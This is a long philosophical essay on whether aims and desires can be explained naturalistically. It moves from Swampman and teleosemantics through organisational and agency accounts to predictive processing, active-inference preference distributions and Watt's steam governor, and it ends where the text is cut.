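In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, Papineau tried to avoid the problem by comparing his theory to chemistry. Chemists discovered that water is H₂O, and imagining some other clear liquid that quenches thirst just as well doesn't refute them. In the same way, Papineau says, teleosemantics is a discovery that the states that play the part of beliefs and desires in the actual world are states with a history of selection. Finding many real Swamppeople would refute the theory, but merely imagining them doesn't.

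This version of the theory leaves open whether the replica has beliefs. The answer depends on whether the word "belief" refers only to the kind of state that plays the part in the actual world, or to whatever would play it in the imagined one. Papineau treated this as a question about English.

A graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, had pushed Papineau to rethink the matter by asking whether it would be all right to kill Swamppeople for meat. Papineau first thought that they might be conscious even if they had no beliefs. But most people who eat beef think cows are conscious. They object to killing people because people have plans and relationships, and a replica without beliefs would have neither. So he decided that we care morally about the role that beliefs and desires play, whatever fills it. This answer is sensible but concedes a lot, because if the replica has everything we care about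 in a person's aims, selection begins to look like an explanation of how aims arose rather than of what they are.

Papineau had hardened his view by the time of *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences* (2022), where he says that the replica definitely wouldn't represent anything. He was replying to Peter Schulte, who had pointed out that not every discovery about water, such as that it covers 71 per cent of the earth, tells us its nature. We say that water's nature is to be H₂O because this explains how water behaves. A history of selection doesn't similarly explain what a brain state does now, since the replica's states do the same things without one.

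Papineau answers that the nature of a kind may explain why the same features keep occurring together, and needn't explain how each member works. Systems that represent things tend to recognise one object through many cues, build complicated signals out of simpler ones, and adjust by learning. Such systems have evolved many times in separate lineages, and they share these features because they were all selected for fitting behaviour to circumstances.

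He compares them with the aerial insectivores, such as swallows, bats and dragonflies, which have keen senses and large mouths because their ancestors all had to catch insects in flight. He says nothing can be an aerial insectivore unless selection has shaped it for that life. But if the lightning had made a swallow that now catches midges over the swamp, it would seem very odd to deny that it is an aerial insectivore. Selection explains why there are so many such animals and why they look alike, but whether *this* bird catches insects in flight depends on what it does. Perhaps whether a creature wants something also depends on what it does. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, also argues that teleosemanticists can't avoid the problem by calling the replica fictitious.

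Papineau's position contains some tension, because he also counts learning as a kind of selection. The replica should therefore start to acquire functions as soon as experience strengthens some of its connections at the expense of others.

### The replica's first afternoon

Nicholas Shea, a philosopher of cognitive science, makes recent history part of his theory from the start. In his terms, an outcome is a *task function* of a system if

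1. the system produces it in response to a range of inputs, and in a range of conditions that could affect success; and
2. producing it in the past helps to explain, in a systematic way, why the system is now around and disposed to produce it.

The second condition can hold because of natural selection, learning from feedback, or a direct contribution to keeping the organism alive. (Shea also counts what a designer intended, but not when he is explaining where content comes from.)

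Shea imagines two monkeys that lightning has just created. One reaches for any grape it sees, and the other reaches 15 degrees to the right of it. He thinks that at first neither is getting anything right or wrong. After a while, the first monkey has eaten some grapes, which has helped to keep it alive and taught it to go on reaching. If its hand then misses a grape, it has failed. Reaching to the right has done nothing comparable for the second monkey.

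So on Shea's view the replica has no functions when it appears and then acquires them one at a time. Getting enough air could be among the earliest, since the replica breathes harder as it climbs out of the swamp and would soon die if it didn't. Getting water could become a function once drinking has helped keep the replica alive or has rewarded it. Greeting Davidson's friends could become one once their smiles have encouraged it to greet them again.

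Shea doesn't rely on what would help the replica in future, because almost any behaviour would help in some circumstances. He also thinks a full explanation has two parts. The machinery inside the replica explains how it reliably gets water, and its history explains why it has machinery that does this. When the replica first appears, it has no history, so the second part is missing.

Learning can also produce functions that do the animal no good. A rat may learn to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres in its brain. The pressing then has a task function, although it helps neither the rat nor its descendants. Allowing for such functions is an advantage over theories that rely on survival alone, since people want many things that are bad for them.

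But suppose the replica sets off for its first drink, slips on the bank and breaks its ankle before it reaches the stream. Most of us would say that it had failed to get a drink. On Shea's account it hadn't failed at anything, although the same slip later in the day, after it had managed to drink, would count as a failure. Shea can reply that his theory is about simpler systems inside the brain, not about what a whole person wants. That is fair, but then we need an argument to extend the theory to wanting. If the first drink doesn't change what the replica would choose, it is hard to see how it could turn a mere movement into an attempt.

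The second monkey may also show more than Shea allows. If, on the first day, it closes its hand on nothing, looks at the grape and tries again, we already have some evidence that it wanted the grape. We don't have that evidence if it misses and wanders off content.

### Parts that keep each other going

A different group of theories traces aims to how an organism's parts sustain each other. These theories develop Jonas's thought that a living thing must keep working to exist. Nahas and Sachs, in *What's at Stake in the Debate over Naturalizing Teleology?*, explain the central idea with a cannon. The barrel channels the energy of the exploding gunpowder so that the ball flies out of one end. The barrel is a *constraint*, which is roughly something that channels a process while staying much the same itself. Firing the cannon doesn't repair the barrel, so people have to, but in a living cell,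 constraints channel energy into rebuilding other constraints.

A set of constraints has *closure* if each one depends on at least one other in the set to keep existing, and at least one other depends on it. A bacterium's membrane holds its enzymes together. Some of those enzymes speed up the reactions that make new membrane, and others help make the machinery that builds enzymes. All these parts wear out, and none would last long without the rest. The cell still has to take in food from outside, so it is closed in its constraints but open to matter and energy. The flagellum, a whip-like thread, also belongs to the set, because the cell builds it and its beating helps feed the cell by driving it toward food.

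In 2009, Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno used this kind of mutual dependence to define functions. Roughly, a part's function is what it contributes to maintaining an organisation that in turn maintains the part, and the goal of the whole organisation is to go on existing. The heart's function is to pump blood, since the blood keeps the rest of the body alive, and the rest of the body keeps the heart alive.

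A candle flame also helps to maintain itself. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, and the hot gas rises and draws in fresh air. But the flame doesn't make the wax or the wick, and it has no separate parts that do different jobs for each other. Mossio and his colleagues require such a division of labour, so they exclude the flame. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon excludes it for a similar reason. He requires at least two processes broadly like the flame, each of which stops the other from running down.

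The replica does well by this standard, which doesn't depend on ancestry. Its heart pumps blood to the muscles that work its lungs, and its lungs supply oxygen to its heart, so within a few beats each is helping to keep the other going.

### Does survival set a standard?

One difficulty is that too many things help to keep a body going. Suppose a man's stiff knee keeps him out of a war in which most of his friends die. The knee has helped to preserve his body, and his body preserves the knee, so staying stiff seems to be one of the knee's functions. A defender could count only what a part contributes when the body is running normally. But the stiffness seems abnormal because we compare it with how human knees usually work, and it is hard to say which animals are human without mentioning descent.

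History is needed in other places too. A kidney that has stopped working contributes nothing to the body, so we can't say from the present organisation alone that it is failing to do its job. Ovaries are also a problem, because they don't keep a woman alive. Defenders have replied that parents and children are stages of a single organisation that lasts longer than either, but this makes a part's function depend on a lineage again. And if a part has to owe its existence to the organisation it serves, then none of the replica's parts has a function at first, because the lightning produced them all. A defender could accept this, since the body soon starts replacing its molecules, but her theory would then be closer to Shea's than it first appeared.

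A more basic question is why continued existence should set a standard at all. As Fulda presents the argument in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, an organism ought to produce certain effects because it can't exist without them. But a flame needs oxygen to keep burning, and we don't think it *ought* to have any. Adding parts to the loop makes the organism more impressive, but doesn't obviously turn what it must do to last into what it ought to do. Fulda adds that failing isn't the same as ceasing to exist. An animal that tries to eat an insect and misses has failed, but it will probably survive.

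Some standards sort behaviour into correct and incorrect without giving anyone much reason to obey. Papineau's example is the rule, in some circles, that it is incorrect to wear socks with sandals. Survival can supply a standard of this weak kind, but so could anything else, such as getting as warm as possible. The best defence of using survival as the standard is that it explains why an organism's parts are there. The enzymes in a bacterium exist today because earlier enzymes kept the cell alive, not because they warmed it slightly. I think this is enough to let us say that a kidney is working badly.

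Even if we knew everything about how a person's organs sustain each other, we might still not know what she is aiming at. When a prisoner goes on hunger strike, her liver and muscles release their reserves and keep her alive for weeks, while she refuses food for the sake of something she ranks above staying alive.

### Do bacteria have agency?

Fulda thinks the organisational account shows where agents fit among physical causes, but still needs to show what we gain by explaining their behaviour through goals. A cheetah chasing a gazelle turns left if the gazelle turns left and right if the gazelle turns right. The goal of catching the gazelle explains why one turn rather than another was appropriate, while the fact that cheetahs have to eat to survive does not.

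The philosopher Denis Walsh's *dynamical* account begins with such patterns. On this account, an agent has goals, a repertoire of possible responses, and surroundings that contain *affordances*, features that help or hinder it in reaching its goals. Glucose is an affordance for a bacterium because it provides nourishment. The bacterium therefore selects a swimming pattern from its repertoire that leads up the glucose gradient, and it would have selected another if conditions had been different.

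An affordance is something that bears on a goal, and a goal is an end state that a system tends to reach by responding to affordances. Fulda accepts this circularity and compares agency to viscosity. Physicists describe how honey and milk resist flowing by using other large-scale terms, such as density, without mentioning molecules. Fulda proposes combining the two accounts, using the dynamical one to define agency and closure of constraints to explain what physically produces it.

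The combination would show that agency needs no vital force. But agency is harder to measure than viscosity, since an experimenter has to name a goal first. And if "goal" is a basic term in the theory, the theory isn't a naturalistic account of aims.

In *Biological agency*, a critique in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) reject the whole approach. They recognise two kinds of goal-directedness. One is adaptation, which natural selection explains. The other is cognitive and perhaps limited to a few lineages with complex nervous systems. They see nothing else common to yeast, ferns and mammals that biologists need the word "agency" to describe.

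They agree with Okasha that behaviour doesn't settle what the goal is, since animals reliably end up dead from a wide range of starting points, but death isn't their goal. They also discuss how *E. coli* switches from digesting glucose to lactose when glucose runs low. We could call this a choice, but some chemical mixtures also switch between stable patterns when conditions change, and if switching were enough for agency, these mixtures would have to count as agents too.

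Advocates of agency often point out that the whole affects the parts. DiFrisco and Gawne agree, but deny that we need goals to explain it. For example, the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane opens and closes channels in the membrane, and the channels in turn change the voltage. Physiologists study this loop as they study any other mechanism, by altering one thing and measuring another.

Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, complains that DiFrisco and Gawne "have tilted at a broad target". He agrees that claiming neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency would be bold and would need strong proof. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, defend a more modest use of goals. They argue that an explanation that mentions a goal can be shorter than a step-by-step account of how something works, and can suggest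 how it might function. This seems right, but it could be true of an organism that had no aims.

DiFrisco and Gawne would have to say that the replica has no adaptations, and so no goals of the first kind. It might still have goals of the second kind, which are unrelated to reproduction. They think we can test for these only where we can ask someone what is going on in her mind. If we ask the replica why it is walking toward Davidson's house, it will say that it wants to finish an article. That answer passes the test, unless Davidson was right that the replica's words mean nothing yet, in which case we can't test it this way.

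### Feeling thirsty

Perhaps the replica wants water simply because it feels thirsty. Some philosophers, including Terence Horgan and John Tienson, hold that experiences are about things by their very nature. Seeing a tomato, for example, presents something red and round, regardless of the experience's cause or the perceiver's evolutionary history. They call this *phenomenal intentionality*. If experience depends only on the present state of the brain, the replica has the experiences Davidson would have had, and apparently many of his aims too.

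One naturalist reply is that the replica has the feeling of thirst, but the feeling isn't about water. Papineau was willing to say that the replica might be conscious without having beliefs or desires. A feeling doesn't always settle what would satisfy it. For example, a woman may feel restless all evening without being able to tell whether she wants food, company or sleep. The replica's thirst is more definite, since it leads the replica to the stream and stops after a drink. But the feeling's connection with water may lie in what it makes the replica do, rather than in how it feels.

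Another reply is that experience itself consists in representing things. A philosopher who combines this view with teleosemantics must say that the replica feels nothing, so she can reject the argument from its experiences. But this is hard to accept. If the replica put its hand in a fire and screamed, she would have to say that, because it had the wrong past, it wasn't in pain.

Experience also seems to account for too few aims. Davidson could intend, while asleep, to finish an article by the spring. A defender can say that the intention counts as his because it would produce certain conscious thoughts if he woke up and considered the matter. But that brings back Millikan's question about which claims about what would happen count.

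The appeal to experience is most convincing for pain, because it is hard to believe that the replica with its hand in the fire doesn't care whether the burning stops. Even so, a naturalist has to explain the badness of the pain rather than assume it. She has to say what about the replica's brain makes one state worse for the replica than another, and whether that is the feeling itself or the urge to pull the hand away.

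## Desires as predictions: the animal in a dark room

Some neuroscientists think the urge to pull a hand out of a fire is a kind of prediction. On their view, the brain predicts the signals of a comfortable hand, and the person pulls the hand away because that makes the prediction true. The idea belongs to *predictive processing*, the theory that brains work by reducing the mismatch between the sensory input they predict and the input they receive. If it is correct, we might be able to explain aims without treating desires as a separate kind of mental state. Critics reply with the case of an animal in a dark, silent room, where little happens and so few predictions go wrong.

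### Two ways to remove an error

According to the theory, a brain has a *generative model*, a probabilistic model of how hidden states of the world produce what it senses. The brain uses this model to predict its input, and the difference between the predicted and actual input is the *prediction error*. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, describe two ways to remove this error. Suppose a mouse predicts the signals of a full stomach but gets those of an empty one. The mouse can revise the prediction and conclude that it is hungry, or it can eat until the prediction comes true.

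Which of these happens depends on *precision*, a measure of how reliable the brain takes a prediction or a signal to be. Suppose the mouse predicts a body temperature of 37 degrees, but its nerves report 33. In the simplest case, its new estimate is an average of the two, weighted by the precision of the prediction, $w_p$, and of the signal, $w_s$:

$$\text{estimate}=\frac{37\,w_p+33\,w_s}{w_p+w_s}.$$

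The estimate is 34 degrees if the signal is three times as precise as the prediction, and 36 if the prediction is three times as precise as the signal. If the prediction is much more precise still, the estimate stays close to 37, and the mouse can remove the error only by warming itself up.

The theory explains bodily movement in the same way. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of an already raised arm, and reflexes contract the muscles until the sensations match. The philosopher Andy Clark extends this to desire, arguing that wanting a glass of water is predicting that one is drinking it, which produces errors until one drinks.

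### Why would it leave?

A creature that only minimises prediction error seems to have no reason to leave a dark room. Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, argue that this is a serious difficulty for attempts to explain the whole mind by prediction. Klein (2018) notes in *What do predictive coders want?* that David Mumford had already compared perfect prediction to nirvana in 1992, but as an observation about the cortex's goal rather than as an objection.

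Hunger in a dark room is easy to predict. Klein imagines lying there with his eyes shut and predicting its course: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die." Anyone who gives the obvious answer, that hunger would drive the animal out, still has to explain why it would do so when the animal has predicted it correctly.

Anil Seth and his colleagues suggest that leaving the dark room increases prediction error for a while but reduces it in the long run, because the animal learns about the world. This probably explains some exploration. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), object that Seth's group doesn't say how long the long run is. They also point out that people replay favourite songs, which teach them little, and that a terminally ill woman may take the trip she has always dreamed of, though she won't live to use what she learns.

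Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who did most to develop the theory, has a different answer. He thinks a dark room *is* surprising, because "we do not expect to occupy dark rooms". He measures surprise by *surprisal*, which for an observation $o$ is $-\ln P(o)$, where $P(o)$ is the probability that the creature's own model gives it. Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues (2018), in *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, give the example of a human body, for which 37 degrees is unsurprising and 29 or 41 is very surprising. If a mouse's model gives an empty stomach a probability of 0.01, an empty stomach has a surprisal of 4.6 nats, however easily an observer could have seen it coming. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.)

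On this view, the dark room problem rests on a misunderstanding of the word "surprise", as *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* puts it. A reviewer of the textbook *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* recently gave the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith the same reply after he restated the objection.

The reply does get the mouse out of the room, as Sun and Firestone accept. But it relies on the mouse giving an empty stomach a low probability and not revising that probability from experience. After a week of hunger, a mouse that learned in the ordinary way would come to expect an empty stomach, and the surprisal would shrink to almost nothing, so the reply needs something that prevents this learning.

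*Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) shows that defenders of the view that desires are predictions have given two different accounts of desire, often without distinguishing them. In the *optimistic* theory, a mouse in a dark room stubbornly predicts that things will go well. In the *preference* theory, it compares possible plans with a separate record of the outcomes it prefers.

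### Stubborn optimism

On the optimistic theory, a mouse in the dark keeps predicting a full stomach with such high precision that hunger doesn't change the prediction. The prediction error grows until the mouse goes out and eats. The mouse therefore has to keep expecting better conditions than it has, because if it revised its prediction to match its hunger, it would stay where it was.

Sun and Firestone think this explanation is either false or trivial. It is false if animals don't actually predict whether they will linger in rooms. If we add such predictions whenever we need them, it is trivial, since we could equally say that people dance because they predict that they won't stand still. Sun and Firestone compare this with the psychologist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky replied that "reinforcing" explains nothing if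 it applies to anything anyone does.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism* (2020), answer that theorists can't add predictions as they like, because a prediction's precision has to come from somewhere. Some predictions about the body, such as those about blood sugar, are precise from birth. Others become precise through repetition, which is how habits form, and people pick up still others from parents and friends. In a hunger striker, political expectations temporarily outweigh those from the stomach. They say that once we specify a creature's body, surroundings and initial expectations, everything else it does must follow from minimising prediction error in the long term. They add that ordinary psychology also has empty explanations, such as that people give to charity because they want to be charitable.

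This is a good answer if we can measure precision without looking at the behaviour we want to explain. Placebo experiments are a promising example, because experimenters can change how confident people are that a treatment will relieve their pain, and this changes how much relief they get. An equivalent experiment for giving to charity is harder to imagine.

Sun and Firestone then add a drip that supplies nutrients and a thermostat that keeps the room at the right temperature, so that every bodily prediction comes true. Most people would still want to leave. A defender of the theory can say that people also predict walks in the hills and evenings with friends, but Sun and Firestone reply that these predictions are "optimistic" only because people want those things. An ascetic's optimistic prediction might be a day alone. So the theory seems to explain desires in terms of desires.

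I think Friston and Clark can avoid the circularity by dropping the word "optimistic". A prediction can be stubborn because of how a brain is built, and we can describe that without mentioning what anyone wants. But the theory would then need a stubborn prediction for everything people want for its own sake, so its list of predictions would be about as long as the old list of desires.

A worse problem for the theory is that people often predict things they hope to prevent. A man going to a party predicts that he will drink too much, so he leaves his bank card at home and asks his friends to watch him. If people act to fulfil their confident predictions, he should drink more because of his, and his friends, who now predict the same thing, should encourage him to drink.

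Van de Cruys and colleagues hold that the muscles are engaged by precise predictions about the position and movement of the body. A prediction about how an evening will go, or about a stock-market crash, needn't engage them. They could use this to answer the case of the man at the party, but it means that some predictions move the body while others only describe what is coming. That is very close to the distinction between desires and beliefs that the theory was supposed to replace.

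### One state with two jobs

Yon and colleagues argue that a single prediction can't do both jobs at once. Suppose a woman's hand is by her side and she wants to pick up a mug. For her to move, the prediction that her hand is on the mug must have high precision. But in these models, giving more precision to the prediction means giving less to the signal from her hand, as in the weighted average for the mouse's temperature. The models therefore imply that she would stop perceiving where her hand is until it reaches the mug. In fact, people can perceive their movements while making them, and they correct a reach when something disturbs it halfway.

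Klein mentions a related worry. On most versions of the theory, people perceive whatever their brain's best hypothesis predicts. If a person's best hypothesis is that her hand is already on the mug, she would hallucinate that it is there, and the hallucination would cause her to act.

The natural reply is that a higher level of the brain predicts a hand on the mug while a lower one keeps track of where the hand is. Yon and colleagues allow that some levels don't distinguish beliefs from desires, but they think the distinction has to appear somewhere. They also point to drug addiction, in which people can feel a strong compulsion to take a drug even when they expect no pleasure from it.

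Van de Cruys and colleagues respond that direction of fit isn't fixed. A girl may see herself as brilliant at mathematics. This self-image works as a goal while she strives to live up to it, then becomes an ordinary belief about herself when she finds she isn't that good. This does seem to happen, but it shows that a state can change roles, whereas the woman reaching for the mug needs both roles filled at once.

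Klein's most discussed argument, from *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021), concerns a thirsty woman who learns that her tap water is contaminated. Predictive coding explains why she normally drinks by a prediction such as "when I'm thirsty, I drink water". This prediction has to resist revision, or she could get rid of the error by deciding that she doesn't drink when thirsty. But she ought to revise it as soon as she hears about the contamination, so it has to be both unrevisable and revisable.

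One could build in an exception for contaminated water, but she would also need exceptions for religious fasts, hunger strikes and many other circumstances, and nobody is born knowing about all of these. Junker and colleagues explain that she couldn't acquire the exceptions through ordinary learning either, because a prediction open to ordinary evidence would also weaken whenever she went thirsty for a long time. The case is easy to explain if we allow her desires as well as beliefs. She still believes what the evidence supports, and now prefers bottled water to tap water.

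Van de Cruys and colleagues would say that the news changes the precision of her predictions. But then we need to know what makes that change. If she adjusts the precision to suit her purposes, we have explained her purposes by positing an agent inside her with its own purposes.

A better reply is that she also predicts, even more stubbornly, that she will stay healthy. Her model connects contaminated water with illness, so this prediction can override the prediction that she will drink, without a list of exceptions. But to work this out, she has to compare what would happen if she drank with what would happen if she didn't. The optimistic theory, as stated, has only predictions about what *is* happening, so it needs a way to evaluate alternatives.

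### Scoring plans

Friston and his colleagues introduced such a method in 2015. The agent considers several plans, which the literature calls *policies*, and gives each one a score, its *expected free energy*. The lower the score, the more likely the agent is to follow the plan. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, write the score for each future moment as

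$$G=\text{risk}+\text{ambiguity}-\text{novelty},$$

and add up the scores for all the moments that the plan covers.

*Risk* measures how far the outcomes that the agent expects from the plan are from the ones it prefers. Its preferences take the form of a probability distribution $P^*(s)$ over states $s$, the *preference distribution*. If $Q(s)$ is the probability of reaching state $s$ under the plan, then

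$$\text{risk}=\sum_s Q(s)\ln\frac{Q(s)}{P^*(s)}.$$

This quantity, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

*Ambiguity* is how uncertain the agent would be, on average, about its observations if it knew which state it was in. If a mouse goes somewhere so foggy that food looks like food half the time and like a stone the other half, its ambiguity there is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. The ambiguity term steers the mouse toward places where it can see what is there.

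*Novelty* is how much the agent expects to learn about its model of which observations each state produces or where its actions lead. It has a minus sign because learning makes a plan more attractive. The mouse may therefore be tempted to enter an unexplored passage even if it has no particular reason to expect food there.

This model separates what the agent believes about the world from what it prefers. Junker and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that prefers seeing red to seeing blue but lives where everything is blue. It learns to expect blue everywhere, but its preference for red does not change. On the optimistic theory, it would have to keep expecting red.

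### A mouse that prefers a gamble

Suppose a mouse in a dark room has a preference distribution of 0.9 for food and 0.1 for the dark. It can tell the two apart perfectly and already knows where its actions lead, so ambiguity and novelty are zero and only risk matters. It has three plans.

| Plan | Calculation | Risk in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the dark | $\ln\frac{1}{0.1}$ | 2.30 |
| Go where there is a 0.8 chance of food, and otherwise end up in the dark | $0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.9}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.1}$ | 0.04 |
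| Go where food is certain | $\ln\frac{1}{0.9}$ | 0.11 |

Staying has by far the worst score, so the mouse leaves, even though it can predict the dark perfectly. In that respect the theory solves the dark room problem. But the mouse also ranks a 0.8 chance of food above guaranteed food, which is odd for an animal that is supposed to prefer food.

An agent that maximised expected utility would never rank the gamble above both of its possible outcomes, as the mouse does. Such an agent gives each outcome a number and chooses the plan with the highest average. If food is worth $u_f$ and the dark is worth $u_d$, the gamble is worth $0.8u_f+0.2u_d$, which always lies between $u_d$ and $u_f$ and so can't exceed both.

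To see where the difference comes from, we can split risk into two parts:

$$\text{risk}=-\sum_s Q(s)\ln P^*(s)\;-\;H(Q).$$

The first part is an average penalty, with larger penalties for outcomes the agent prefers less. An agent that minimised only this part would maximise expected utility, with $\ln P^*(s)$ as the utility of $s$. The formula then subtracts the second part, $H(Q)$, the entropy of the plan's outcomes, which measures how uncertain they are. The gamble has an average penalty of 0.54 and an entropy of 0.50, which leaves 0.04. Certain food has an average penalty of only 0.11, but its entropy is zero, so its total remains 0.11.

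The mouse is trying to match a distribution rather than get as much as possible of what it ranks highest. Its ideal plan gives exactly a 0.9 chance of food and has a risk of zero. That would make sense if the numbers described how a mouse should divide its time, with nine evenings out feeding for every one in the nest, but it makes much less sense as an account of what a hungry mouse wants tonight.

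One way to reduce the problem is to make the preference distribution sharper. Theorists often build it from utilities, using

$$P^*(s)\propto e^{\beta u(s)},$$

where a larger $\beta$ concentrates the probability on the best outcomes. This has the form of the Boltzmann distribution in physics, which, as Gottwald and Braun (2020) explain in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, is a compromise between getting the best average value and being as uncertain as possible. Doubling the mouse's $\beta$ changes its odds in favour of food from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1. The risk of certain food is then 0.01 and that of the gamble 0.39, so the mouse takes the certain food.

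It would still rank a gamble with a chance of exactly 81 in 82 slightly above certainty. This kind of oddity disappears only in the limit as $\beta$ tends to infinity and the average cost far outweighs the entropy. Torresan and colleagues cite a proof that, for a kind of agent that plans recursively, minimising expected free energy also maximises reward when the preference distribution comes from rewards in this way.

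### Nine squares

Torresan and colleagues tested how much the choice of preference distribution matters. Their simulated agents start in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid and have to reach the bottom right corner in four moves. Six of the 256 possible plans succeed, since the agent has to move down twice and right twice, in any order. The agents can see which square they are on but have to learn where each move leads.

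Torresan and colleagues varied the preference distribution in two ways. A *hard* goal puts nearly all the probability on one square, while a *soft* goal spreads it over several, with more on those closer to the goal. They also gave some agents a single distribution for the whole journey and others a different one for each step, which marked out a route. Ten agents of each kind made 200 attempts each.

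| | A goal for every step | Only the final goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | All ten agents succeed on every attempt from the eighth on | Slower to learn, with a sharp drop in success around attempt 50; on the goal square 14.2% of the time |
| Soft | Slower to learn, with occasional failures even late on | Slower to learn, with a deeper drop around attempt 50; on the goal square 15% of the time |

(An agent can reach the goal only on the last of an attempt's five time steps, so it can score at most 20 per cent by that measure.) After the drop, at least 60 per cent of the agents with only a final goal succeeded on most attempts. They also found all six routes and learned more about the grid, so they might cope better if something blocked one.

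Agents with only a final goal sometimes gave better scores to plans that failed than to plans that worked, for the same reason that the mouse gambled. An agent that has rarely tried a plan is unsure where it leads, so its $Q$ is spread out. A spread-out distribution differs less from a sharp preference than a confident prediction of the wrong square does.

This effect can be large, as an invented example shows. Suppose the preference distribution gives the goal square 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. A familiar, successful route takes the agent through three other squares before the goal. Each of those three steps has a risk of $\ln(1/0.01)$, or 4.61 nats, and the last step has a risk of 0.08, for a total of 13.9. If the agent has no idea where an unfamiliar plan leads, and gives every square a chance of 1/9 at every step, each step has a risk of only 1.91, and the total over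 four steps is 7.6. The unfamiliar plan looks much better, although it may never reach the goal. An agent with a goal for every step avoids this problem, because the right route matches its preferences at each step.

Two things kept the agents from doing worse. The score for how well a plan fits past observations counted against the unfamiliar plans, though not always by enough. The agents also chose the move with the highest total probability across all the plans that recommended it, rather than following the most probable plan, so the six good plans could together outweigh a single bad one. Torresan and colleagues also see an advantage in the trap, since it gives the agents another incentive to try plans they know little about.

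### Where do the preferences come from?

The agents in the grid head for the bottom right corner because Torresan and colleagues wrote that corner into the agents' preference distributions. The researchers acknowledge that minimising free energy doesn't produce goals by itself, and that choosing a preference distribution is effectively the same as designing the rewards for an agent that learns from reward.

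An agent might instead learn its preferences. In a 2021 proposal by Noor Sajid and her colleagues, which Junker and colleagues discuss, an agent comes to prefer the outcomes it observes most often. Junker and colleagues imagine such an agent in an Italian village with one restaurant. It orders at random, gets spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, starts to favour it, and then eats it every night for the rest of its life. In Sajid's simulations, an agent that met obstacles more often than its goal learned to seek out the obstacles. Familiarity can make people fond of things, but they don't come to prefer a toothache they have had for most of the year, and one mouthful can put somebody off a dish for good.

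This learning rule also removes the separation between expectation and preference that made the preference theory attractive. If the same evidence shapes what the agent expects and what it prefers, the agent in the blue world will come to prefer blue. Junker and colleagues conclude that defenders must either keep the simple view that everything in the mind is a belief that changes with the evidence, and leave much of motivation unexplained, or explain more by letting preferences change according to their own rules, which amounts to including desires under another name.

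Defenders have been inconsistent about this. A 2022 textbook by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston describes a preference as simply a belief about what the agent will do and encounter. In *Active Inference* (2026), Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, including Friston, say that the approach explicitly separates belief-like states from desire-like ones. The 2022 wording may be less radical than it sounds, because in this literature any probability distribution counts as a "belief", and what matters is how the agent uses it.

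The number 0.9 is a preference for food only because the mouse follows the plan with the *lowest* risk. If we rewired the mouse to follow the plan with the highest risk, the same 0.9 would make it stay in the dark, and we would have to describe it as avoiding food. The same goes for the quantity in the woman's brain that is larger for bread than for crackers.

The preference theory therefore meets many of the ordering proposal's requirements. Unlike the torpedo and *E. coli*, the mouse models states that haven't happened, ranks the plans that lead to them, and acts because of the ranking. The mouse can also fail, or set off for food that isn't there.

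But the theory assumes that one entry in the mouse's preference distribution is about food, rather than about a smell or a full stomach, and it doesn't explain why that entry is 0.9. Natural selection may well have set the number, because mice that were content in the dark starved. Selection, rather than prediction, would then explain how the mouse came to have its preference, as it might for a toad or a person. Friston's broader claim that every stable system minimises free energy might supply a preference distribution without selection, but it would supply one for a drop of oil as well as for a mouse.

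## Free energy in any stable system: the steam-engine governor

The *free energy principle* is Friston's claim that any system that stays distinct from its surroundings changes as if it were inferring their state. If he is right, a drop of oil and a mouse both behave like predictors, and having a goal may be little more than being stable. The governor that James Watt fitted to his steam engines in 1788 is a useful test because nobody thinks it has a mind.

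### Spinning weights and a valve

The engine's flywheel turns an upright spindle through gears. Two hinged arms hang from the spindle, each with a heavy ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and upward, and a linkage from the arms partly closes the steam valve. The engine then gets less steam and slows down, so the arms sink and open the valve again. In a well-built engine, the arms settle at a steady angle $\psi_0$ from the vertical. The spindle's speed $\Omega$ then satisfies

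$$\Omega^2=\frac{g}{l\cos\psi_0},\qquad \cos\psi_0=\frac{G}{k},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $l$ is the length of the arms, $G$ is the load on the engine and $k$ is a constant of the machine.

Suppose the arms are 30 centimetres long and settle at 45 degrees. The spindle then turns about 65 times a minute. If a weaver connects another loom, which makes the load 8 per cent heavier, the arms settle at about 40 degrees and the spindle turns about 62 times a minute. So the governor keeps the speed steady, but at a slightly lower value when the load is heavier.

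In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to question the view that thinking is computation. An engineer could regulate an engine with a device that measured its speed, calculated a correction and then moved the valve. Watt's governor has no such separate steps. The engine's speed and the angle of the arms affect each other at the same time, and equations for how they change together explain the whole process. Van Gelder thought that equations of this kind, rather than representations, might also be the right way to explain minds. William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle of the arms stands in for the engine's speed, and so represents it.

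### The governor as a predictor

Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, described the same machine as an agent that predicts the angle of its arms. They gave this agent a generative model with two parts:

1. The angle it observes, $\psi$, is a hidden angle plus noise.
2. The hidden angle returns to $\psi_0$ at a rate $\alpha$, apart from random disturbances.

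The agent has an estimate $\mu$ of the hidden angle. Apart from a term that depends on neither the estimate nor the observation, its free energy near the steady state is

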